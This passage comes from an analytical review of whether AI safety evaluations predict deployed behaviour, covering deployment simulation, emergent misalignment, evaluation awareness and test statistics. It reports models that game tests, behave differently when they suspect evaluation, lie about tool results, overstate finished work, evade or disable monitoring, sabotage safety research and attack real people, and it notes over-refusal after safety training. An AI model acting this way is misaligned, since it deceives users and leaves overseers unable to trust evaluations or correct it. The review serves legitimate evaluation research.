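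The likely cause is that splitting a question removes information. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that handled the parts usually did not include the answer options. On a bias question, a call might not include the option "not enough information". In a separate experiment, Gringras gave every call the whole question and then combined the answers. The share of safe answers hardly changed. Of 1,100 open-ended answers, 837 were safe, compared with 843 when the model answered directly.

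The format of a question alone can change the result. Models gave safe answers to the same sycophancy questions about 20 points more often when they wrote freely than when they picked an option. GPT-5.2 had the best multiple-choice score on these questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best open-ended score. However, a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones, so the models' behaviour may have differed less between formats than their scores did.

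The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's share of safe answers by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4, Meta's open-weight model, by 18.8. A developer could correct for a scaffold that lowered every model's score equally, but not for one that helps some models and harms others. If two versions of a model reacted as differently as these two did, a 6-point gain in direct testing could easily become a loss inside a customer's software. Versions of the same model probably react more alike than this, but Gringras did not compare any.

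The experiment used general benchmarks, not medical or legal ones, and the models answered questions rather than carrying out tasks. For agents, the instructions may matter more than the scaffold. When Simhi and colleagues told their simulated managers to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters", Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of avoiding harm to people fell from 56% to under 1%. GPT-4o's fell from 44% to 9%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell only from 96% to 90%. A customer could easily write such an instruction without intending harm.

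Teams of agents may also miss problems that any one of the agents would have caught alone, because each might leave the checking to the others. A core test set that examines one agent at a time could not detect this, even if every score were accurate.

### Training in one domain, testing in another

The comparisons so far have used unmodified models. The most direct way to find out whether an improvement carries over is to change a model and measure the effects on other tests.

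In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives rewards for good ones. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same computing power. One received only standard training. For the other, they replaced 5% of the training data with conversations in which it earned rewards for showing 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law, business and engineering.

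On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 out of 1 and the other model 0.41. The researchers then compared the two models on 53 other evaluations, with different tasks and scoring methods:

- The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and 30 of these gains were statistically significant.
- It did significantly worse on 3.
- The average difference was 9.1 percentage points in its favour, but only 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations built from real users' data.

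A single change improved many alignment evaluations, which is substantial evidence of carry-over and stronger than a correlation between existing models could provide. Across OpenAI's own models, the average correlation between these evaluations was only 0.11, which gives little reason to expect such broad improvement from one change.

Jagadeesh and colleagues did two further training runs to test carry-over between domains. In one, the added conversations were only about health. The resulting model did better than the standard one on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health and significantly worse on one. Its average gain across the 19 was 11.3 points. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the other run, they removed all conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on evaluations of medical and mental health advice.

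The gains seem to come from the behaviour the training rewarded. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the original rewards, but none did when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

Some of the gain came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 24% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13% for the standard model, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But refusals cannot explain all of the gain, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only requests that both models answered.

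These results suggest that a change aimed at honesty and caution in one domain is likely to improve many tests in others. They don't support the stronger claim that no domain gets worse, because results on three evaluations did. A model can also improve and still be unsafe. For example, one that scores 0.40 for avoiding cheating is still an unreliable programmer.

The results also can't show how well the size of one gain predicts the size of another, because the researchers tried only a few versions of one training method. Testing trial-level surrogacy requires a range of different changes, including some that fail. The error bars reflect variation between test questions, but not chance differences between repeated training runs.

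### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Harmful changes can carry over too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The willingness to harm the user seems to have carried over, rather than anything about the code itself.

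Later work found a possible mechanism. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a toxic character. Strengthening these patterns increased misbehaviour on many unrelated tasks. A developer needs this kind of evidence to draw conclusions about domains that do not exist yet, because it explains why the same feature of a model might affect its behaviour everywhere.

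MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, saw a similar spread when a model learned reward hacking, which means earning rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring. At about the same point in training, the model also began trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training restored good behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks. It would have passed chat tests, so such tests are not enough to approve an agent.

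Jagadeesh and colleagues repeated the experiment with medicine as the narrow domain. They trained two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had already been through trait training, and the other was an earlier model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Earlier model | Trait-trained model |
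|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models got worse on every evaluation, but not in the same proportions. For each point lost on the two health evaluations, the earlier model lost about 1.1 points on the other three, and the trait-trained model lost about 0.4. A developer who saw only the fall in health scores could have guessed that other behaviour had also become worse, but not by how much.

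It is unclear how much of this resistance came from the trait training. The trait-trained model had also had a lot of standard reinforcement learning, which may by itself make good behaviour harder to dislodge. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary.

### Can test scores predict how later training will change a model?

Developers and their customers often continue training a model after its safety tests. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined whether the original scores show which models are likely to go wrong after further training. They used 11 small models, the largest at most about a tenth the size of many current open models.

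Each model was trained in three simulated settings: a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and a chatbot for political questions. Another language model played the users and rewarded answers that would please them. Half of these users were easy to exploit because they wanted approval or agreement more than good advice. In one example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replies, "Go for it!" A model could also earn high rewards safely, for example by asking thoughtful questions.

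The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model came to treat the exploitable users than the others, and compared this difference with the models' existing scores on seven safety benchmarks. The table shows the correlations for four benchmarks and for model size. Higher benchmark scores mean safer behaviour, so a useful benchmark should have a strong negative correlation.

| Measure before training | Therapy | Advice | Politics |
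|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Avoiding discrimination | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Ethical choices in text games | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that only the sycophancy benchmark predicts exploitation, and only where exploitation depends on working out what the user wants to hear. Even this link is uncertain, because the benchmark may have been picking out the more capable models. In the advice setting, general capability predicted exploitation slightly better than sycophancy did (0.90), and earlier research found that larger models tend to be more sycophantic.

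The discrimination benchmark is a clearer warning. A better score went with less exploitation in the therapy setting and more in the political one, and both correlations were statistically significant. With 21 correlations between benchmarks and settings, about one should reach significance by chance, so this reversal may not be real. But the correlation between model size and exploitation reversed in the same way, and more strongly. A developer who had studied only the therapy chatbot would have concluded that larger models are safer, which was wrong in the other two settings.

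The researchers traced part of this reversal to a small difference in the instructions. When they told the advice chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller models did. To reproduce the full therapy pattern, they also had to state the users' vulnerability explicitly and remove the clues to it from the users' writing style. Larger models seem better both at heeding explicit warnings and at exploiting subtle hints.

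With only 11 models, the weak correlations do not prove that the other benchmarks are useless, and larger models might behave differently. The users were also simulated. Before the extra training, the researchers ran the models in the same three settings and found that neither size, capability nor sycophancy score was significantly related to how they treated exploitable users. Three versions of the Qwen model showed no sign of exploitation in the therapy setting at that stage, but one of them later became worse than much smaller models. Even a test in the right domain, with the right users, did not predict the effect of the next round of training, which should worry a developer more than the benchmark scores do.

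## Do test results predict misbehaviour in real use?

None of the evidence discussed so far compares safety tests with models' misbehaviour with real users. Developers can make that comparison, but outsiders rarely can because the conversations are private. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made the comparison for four OpenAI releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

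Researchers can treat each step from one model to the next as a trial, comparing the change in a test result with the change in how often the model misbehaves in ChatGPT.

In an earlier paper with a similar aim, *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan suggested that a regulator could show a developer some test results and ask it to predict the results of tests it had not yet run. If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing or block the release. Chan's scheme uses test results to predict other test results, whereas Williams and colleagues tried to forecast what would happen with users.

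### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of messages that users sent to the old model. For each one, the researchers keep the conversation up to that message and replace the old model's reply with one from the new model. The forecast for each kind of misbehaviour is the share of these new replies in which an LLM judge finds it. After the release, the same judge scores a sample of the new model's replies to users.

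The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content, such as hate, sexual material or help with violent crime. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned, concealing uncertainty or claiming to have finished work it has not done. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, leaving out business customers, outside developers, the Codex coding agent and any conversation with an attached file.

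Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The researchers made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and a revised set on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the real results on April 21.

The forecast is tested against a judge's count of misbehaviour, which may differ from the actual amount. A judge that overlooks a certain kind of lie will overlook it in both the simulated and the real replies, so the forecast will look accurate even though it leaves those lies out.

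### More common or less common?

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests. One set, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that have made the company's models misbehave, so it is closer to real use than invented scenarios are. It covered nine of the 20 categories, giving 27 comparisons across the three changes of model. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common.

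| Change in the real rate | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation predicted large changes much better than the curated prompts did. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, help with violent crime fell from 35 to 20 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a fall, but the failure rate on the curated prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Prompts that earlier models failed on are a small and unusual part of what people ask, and a new model can do worse on them while doing better on the rest. Neither method predicted small changes much better than guessing.

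The simulation's advantage over the curated prompts rests on few cases. The simulation was right and the prompts wrong on five of the 13 large changes, and three of those five concern extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the curated extremism prompts, so the prompts could not predict any change, and Williams and colleagues counted these ties as errors. This is fair because a developer relying on the prompts would have had no warning. But harder prompts might have fixed the problem, and without extremism the simulation was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the prompts on 7. Extremist content was also so rare that some of its rates must come from a few replies.

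Before a release, a developer can see where the simulation forecasts a large change, but cannot know which changes will actually be large. Based on the published rates, the simulation forecast a large change in about 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction wrong in two of those.

All nine categories in this comparison concern forbidden content. The conduct categories, such as lying about tools, had no curated test to compare with. The study therefore gives the developer with three core tests some evidence about the refusal test, but it doesn't show whether a curated honesty test predicts a model's dishonesty towards real users.

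### How often?

The simulation also forecasts a rate directly, which curated prompts cannot do because their designers choose them to be hard. To get a rate from curated prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating the three earlier models' test results to their real rates. The simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than these lines did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The count was 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) before the researchers corrected a mistake that had put the curated prompts at a disadvantage. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final result as confirmatory.

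It was harder to outperform a cruder method, which assumes that each misbehaviour will be exactly as common with the new model as with the old one. The table shows rates for five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
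| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. But over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better on average than assuming no change (p = 0.66). It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

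One reason is that the simulation is biased, which matters most when behaviour has changed little between models. It forecast 37 cases of harassment for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 63. It had also underestimated harassment for GPT-5.2, producing 38 cases when the real figure was 56. Scaling GPT-5.2's real figure by the simulated change would have given a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer. The same adjustment would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, so it doesn't always help.

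The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation had forecast. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The simulation also underestimated the rates in four other categories by more than a factor of two. Underestimates are much worse than overestimates for a developer deciding on a release.

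OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across all the forecasts, but errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. According to the paper, even occasional large errors make any single forecast harder to trust, because a predicted jump in misbehaviour might come from a fault in the simulation.

### Where the errors came from

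To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the requests were the same, so any gap between the replayed and real replies had to come from the simulated environment. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was running the model through different software from the live product, and they have since corrected this.

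This slightly eases Li's concern that users bring different requests to a better model. The mix of requests did change, but this harmed the predictions less than the imperfect environment did. However, these four models were fairly similar, and a release with new abilities could change people's requests much more.

The researchers also found that, in a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI updates the standing instructions that ChatGPT's models receive, and people use the product differently at different times of year. Without a randomised comparison, part of each measured change may have had nothing to do with the new model.

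Replaying conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. This is only one example, and it was easy to find because the misbehaviour was fairly common. The researchers knew of no other new kind of misbehaviour in this period.

### What lies behind a correlation of 0.91

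Across 60 forecasts, one for each combination of misbehaviour category and model change, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some misbehaviours are always more common than others, so it is weaker evidence of surrogacy than it looks. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and earlier models also fabricated facts far more often. Any set of forecasts that gets this order roughly right will correlate highly with the real rates.

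Across the 20 categories in the published data for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the real rates at 0.88. The old model's rates correlate with the real rates at 0.87, although they contain no information about GPT-5.4.

Trial-level surrogacy depends on whether larger simulated changes go with larger real ones. A rough calculation from the published figures for the nine content categories gives a correlation of about 0.60 between the logarithms of the simulated and real changes over the 27 comparisons, or an R² of 0.36. Simulated changes are therefore a useful signal of real ones, but a far weaker signal than one would expect from the figure of 0.91.

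The same calculation for the curated prompts gives a correlation of about 0.35. The extremism category again explains the difference, since without it both methods have correlations a little over 0.5. So the simulation clearly did better where the curated tests no longer produced any failures, and it covered categories that had no curated test. Elsewhere, there is little evidence that it tracks changes better.

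None of these figures is a proper estimate of trial-level R². The 27 comparisons come from only three changes of model, and they pool nine different outcomes. Noise in the rarer categories will also have weakened the correlations.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's records, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, collected from users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real rates in ChatGPT for 19 categories of misbehaviour.

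The two sets of rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The 0.65 correlation has the same weakness as the 0.91 correlation, because it also reflects permanent differences between categories.

Sheahan and Carroll therefore ran a second check that removes those differences. Within each of 18 categories, they ranked the models by their real rates and again by their WildChat rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Old public conversations therefore give some information about which model misbehaves more, but not much for choosing between two particular models. In the analysis by Williams and colleagues, WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

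Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six categories that the researchers connect with agent work, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background, as for the other categories. WildChat contains little that resembles such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Even so, testing on WildChat exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the rate in real use.

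Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning from the judge increased the average error for the conduct categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### Agreement with the Petri audit

Sheahan and Carroll then extended the comparison to other companies. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. Petri generates long invented conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight.

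For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973. The two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. The agreement is surprising because one method uses ordinary requests, many of them trivial, and the other uses elaborate traps.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two interpretations and do not know which is correct. The first is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. A developer could then learn about rare, serious misbehaviour from common, minor failures, as the argument for a small core test set requires. The second, more cautious interpretation is that Petri's overall score also depends largely on ordinary failures, such as invented facts or excessive compliance. The two measurements would then agree because they measure the same everyday faults, and neither would reveal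 much about serious misbehaviour.

The cautious reading seems safer because newer models tended to do better on both measures. Any two measures that improve with each generation will give similar rankings of a mix of old and new models, even if they would rank two models of similar age differently. This problem affects most comparisons between models. Someone could test the cautious reading by scoring only the serious failures in Petri's conversations and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

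The study has other limitations. Some points in the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred which models they represented from the release dates. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the models' order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The researchers also didn't know how often other companies' models misbehave with real users, so for those models the study compares one test with another.

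### Coding agents

Everything above concerns chat, where a misbehaving model produces a bad reply. An agent can also delete files or use passwords it finds, and its work is harder to replay because each step depends on the state of other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the responses that the agent's tools would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. When another model was asked to tell real work from simulated work, it at first mistook the simulation for real work only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the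 two were indistinguishable.

OpenAI used the method on 54,218 tasks from its own staff before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 73. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Curated tests of the same two models showed much bigger improvements:

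| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target during hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Causes harm in realistic office tasks, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

All four results favour Astra, so the curated tests matched the simulation in direction, but they differed greatly in size. A developer who expected serious misbehaviour to disappear because it had disappeared from the hacking test would have been far too optimistic. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, a decline that the simulation's total does not show.

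The simulation also leaves the amount of misbehaviour in real use uncertain. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, and OpenAI cautions that results from its own staff do not directly measure safety among customers.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions of real coding work outside OpenAI, drawn from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own use of agents. Agents seriously overstated their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about as many. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 claimed that unfinished work was complete in 0.26% of its replies. The two rates for overstating success are not directly comparable, because a session contains many steps and the judges used different standards. Still, the difference suggests that a developer should not assume that a rate measured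 in chat also applies to coding.

### Replay and the core test set

When a model is already used in a domain, a sample of real requests is a closer proxy for its behaviour there than a curated test set. The requests occur in their natural proportions, so the result is an actual rate of misbehaviour, which the developer can check after release. The developer with three core tests could do this for the clinic if the clinic already used the old version and agreed to share its records. The developer could also replay those records with versions it never released, which ordinary release records leave out, to learn whether behaviour at the clinic worsens when the core score falls.

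Curated tests are still necessary for rare disasters. OpenAI estimates that its simulations cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of showing it even once.

The method has been tested against real outcomes only in one company's chat product, and mostly on one family of models. These tests did not specifically cover clinics or law offices, and OpenAI excluded the business customers most likely to run them. A law firm that has never used the model has no conversations to replay, so the model's developer would have to use conversations from another domain, as Sheahan and Carroll did with WildChat. Their forecasts were least accurate for kinds of work that rarely appear in WildChat.

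## Limits on what a validated test set can show

If a developer has a long record of past changes in which its core score predicted behaviour in the clinic well, it can put some trust in the next score, but four problems remain. The worst failures may be too rare to appear in either the tests or the record. The model may detect the tests and behave differently during them. Training may raise the scores without improving behaviour outside the tests. And once the developer trusts the scores enough to skip trials, it stops collecting the outcomes that would show whether the scores still predict behaviour.

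### Harms too rare to count

A developer can validate its tests against common failures, but has to assume that the tests also predict rare ones. Coding agents seriously overstated their success in about 170 of the 8,600 sessions that Zhang examined, which is enough to check whether a test predicts the problem. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would probably not have appeared in that data.

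For rare harms, the developer may have only a clean result: it ran a set of dangerous prompts and the model answered all of them safely. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

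For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model could pass all of them and still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 prompts with no failures, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

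An upper limit does not tell the developer how strongly a clean result favours a safe model over an unsafe one. For that, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result from the unsafe model divided by the chance of one from the safe model:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_unsafe) / (1 − p_safe)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the safe model. The table compares models whose failure rates differ by a factor of two.

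| Unsafe rate and safe rate | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 46,049 |

If the developer initially thought the two models equally likely, a clean result would lower the probability of the unsafe one from 50% to 7% in the first row, but only to 44% in the second. In the third row, the probability would hardly change.

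A single failure can also be evidence for either model. In the first row, the unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the safe one between two and three times, so one failure favours the safe model. In the second row, one failure favours the unsafe model by a factor of 1.5, which is stronger evidence than a clean result would have been.

These figures are optimistic because test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would then still be consistent with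 a failure rate of up to about 2%.

A clean result also puts no limit on failures with kinds of requests that the test leaves out. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with about 9,000 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This matters less if the benchmarks resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

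More prompts are an expensive way to learn about rare failures. In the second row of the table, each prompt has a 99.9% chance of a safe answer from the unsafe model and a 99.95% chance from the safe one, so a single safe answer reveals almost nothing. A procedure that separates the two kinds of model well needs far fewer trials. For example, suppose an expert who adapts each attack to the model's replies can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the expert fails, the likelihood ratio is

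(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

One failed campaign of this kind is as strong evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the second row, and two independent ones lower the ratio to 1/81. Even if the expert breaks most unsafe models, a failed campaign is strong evidence only if the expert fails much more often against safe models than against unsafe ones. If the expert could also break 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns would be slightly weaker evidence than the single one above.

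Kaur invented these success rates to illustrate the point. To measure real ones, a developer would need reference models that it already knows to be safe or unsafe. It would also have to count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts the expert tried, because each prompt depends on the replies to the earlier ones.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, the developer is measuring the surrogate under conditions that do not hold in deployment. The change would also undermine the rule of three, because 10,000 prompts without a failure would show little beyond how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

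Test recognition is common and has been rising. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice by the model in more than 40% of transcripts, compared with about a third for three earlier models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

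A model can start to reason about being tested without being trained to do so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a stage of o3's training that aimed only at capability. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

These rates do not show how much recognition affects behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect. Two experiments suggest that the effect can be large. In one, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then misbehaved more and mentioned less often that it was being tested. Suppressing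 the features could also have affected its behaviour in other ways, so the result is not conclusive.

The other experiment, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), changed only the prompt. Two versions of Anthropic's Fable model worked on a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

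| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement between versions | 23 points | 46 points |

The new version's improvement looks twice as large when the prompt mentions the benchmark. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. But results from a wider set of planted opportunities to cheat raised a similar concern. Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of them, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next-best model. Elsewhere, it seemed to lie, exaggerate its results and exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, so a developer who relied on the planted opportunities would have expected much better behaviour.

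However, a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. The line about the benchmark hardly changed Fable 5.1's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 often kept misbehaving in tests while reasoning about who might be checking its work. In one of their tests, such reasoning became more common during training, but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.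 The gap was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may ignore a warning to finish the task.

For a surrogate, a constant gap in either direction does little harm. If recognising the tests adds 5 points to the score of every version, the 5 points cancel when the developer compares two versions. What matters is whether the gap changes:

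measured change in score = change in ordinary behaviour + change in the effect of recognition

The developer's core score rose by 6 points. If recognising the tests added 2 points to the old version's score and 8 to the new one's, ordinary behaviour did not improve. A good record from earlier models offers limited protection against this error, because those models may have recognised fewer tests or reacted to them less.

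A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a pass as evidence of safety more than it weakens a failure as evidence of misalignment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident during a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. In simulated repeats, the model frequently argued on invalid grounds that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks the situation is simulated.

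Developers can make tests harder to recognise. AISI simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models suspected a test much less often there than in the standard version of Petri. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, has the same aim. But a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it, and developers need data from real use to confirm that the model behaves the same way there as in tests.

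### Training towards the tests

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) applies the law to AI evaluation, using an earlier classification of four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target. All four could affect the core test set.

The simplest problem is selection on noise. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that all behave equally well, and measures each score with a standard error of 1 point. The best score will on average be about 1.9 points too high, so the developer will see an improvement where there is none. Testing the chosen version again on new items removes this error.

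The relation between test scores and behaviour in deployment may also stop holding at extreme scores. A higher refusal score may go with better judgement between 80 and 95, but a model may be able to gain the last few points only by refusing legitimate requests as well.

The third way corresponds to a treatment that improves the surrogate without helping patients, as evacetrapib did when it raised HDL cholesterol. Training can likewise raise a test score without improving behaviour in deployment. Suppose every scenario in the developer's honesty test features an impatient user. After training on similar examples, the model may learn to admit failures only when a user sounds impatient. Its honesty score would rise, but in the clinic, where most doctors ask politely, it would still report checks it never ran.

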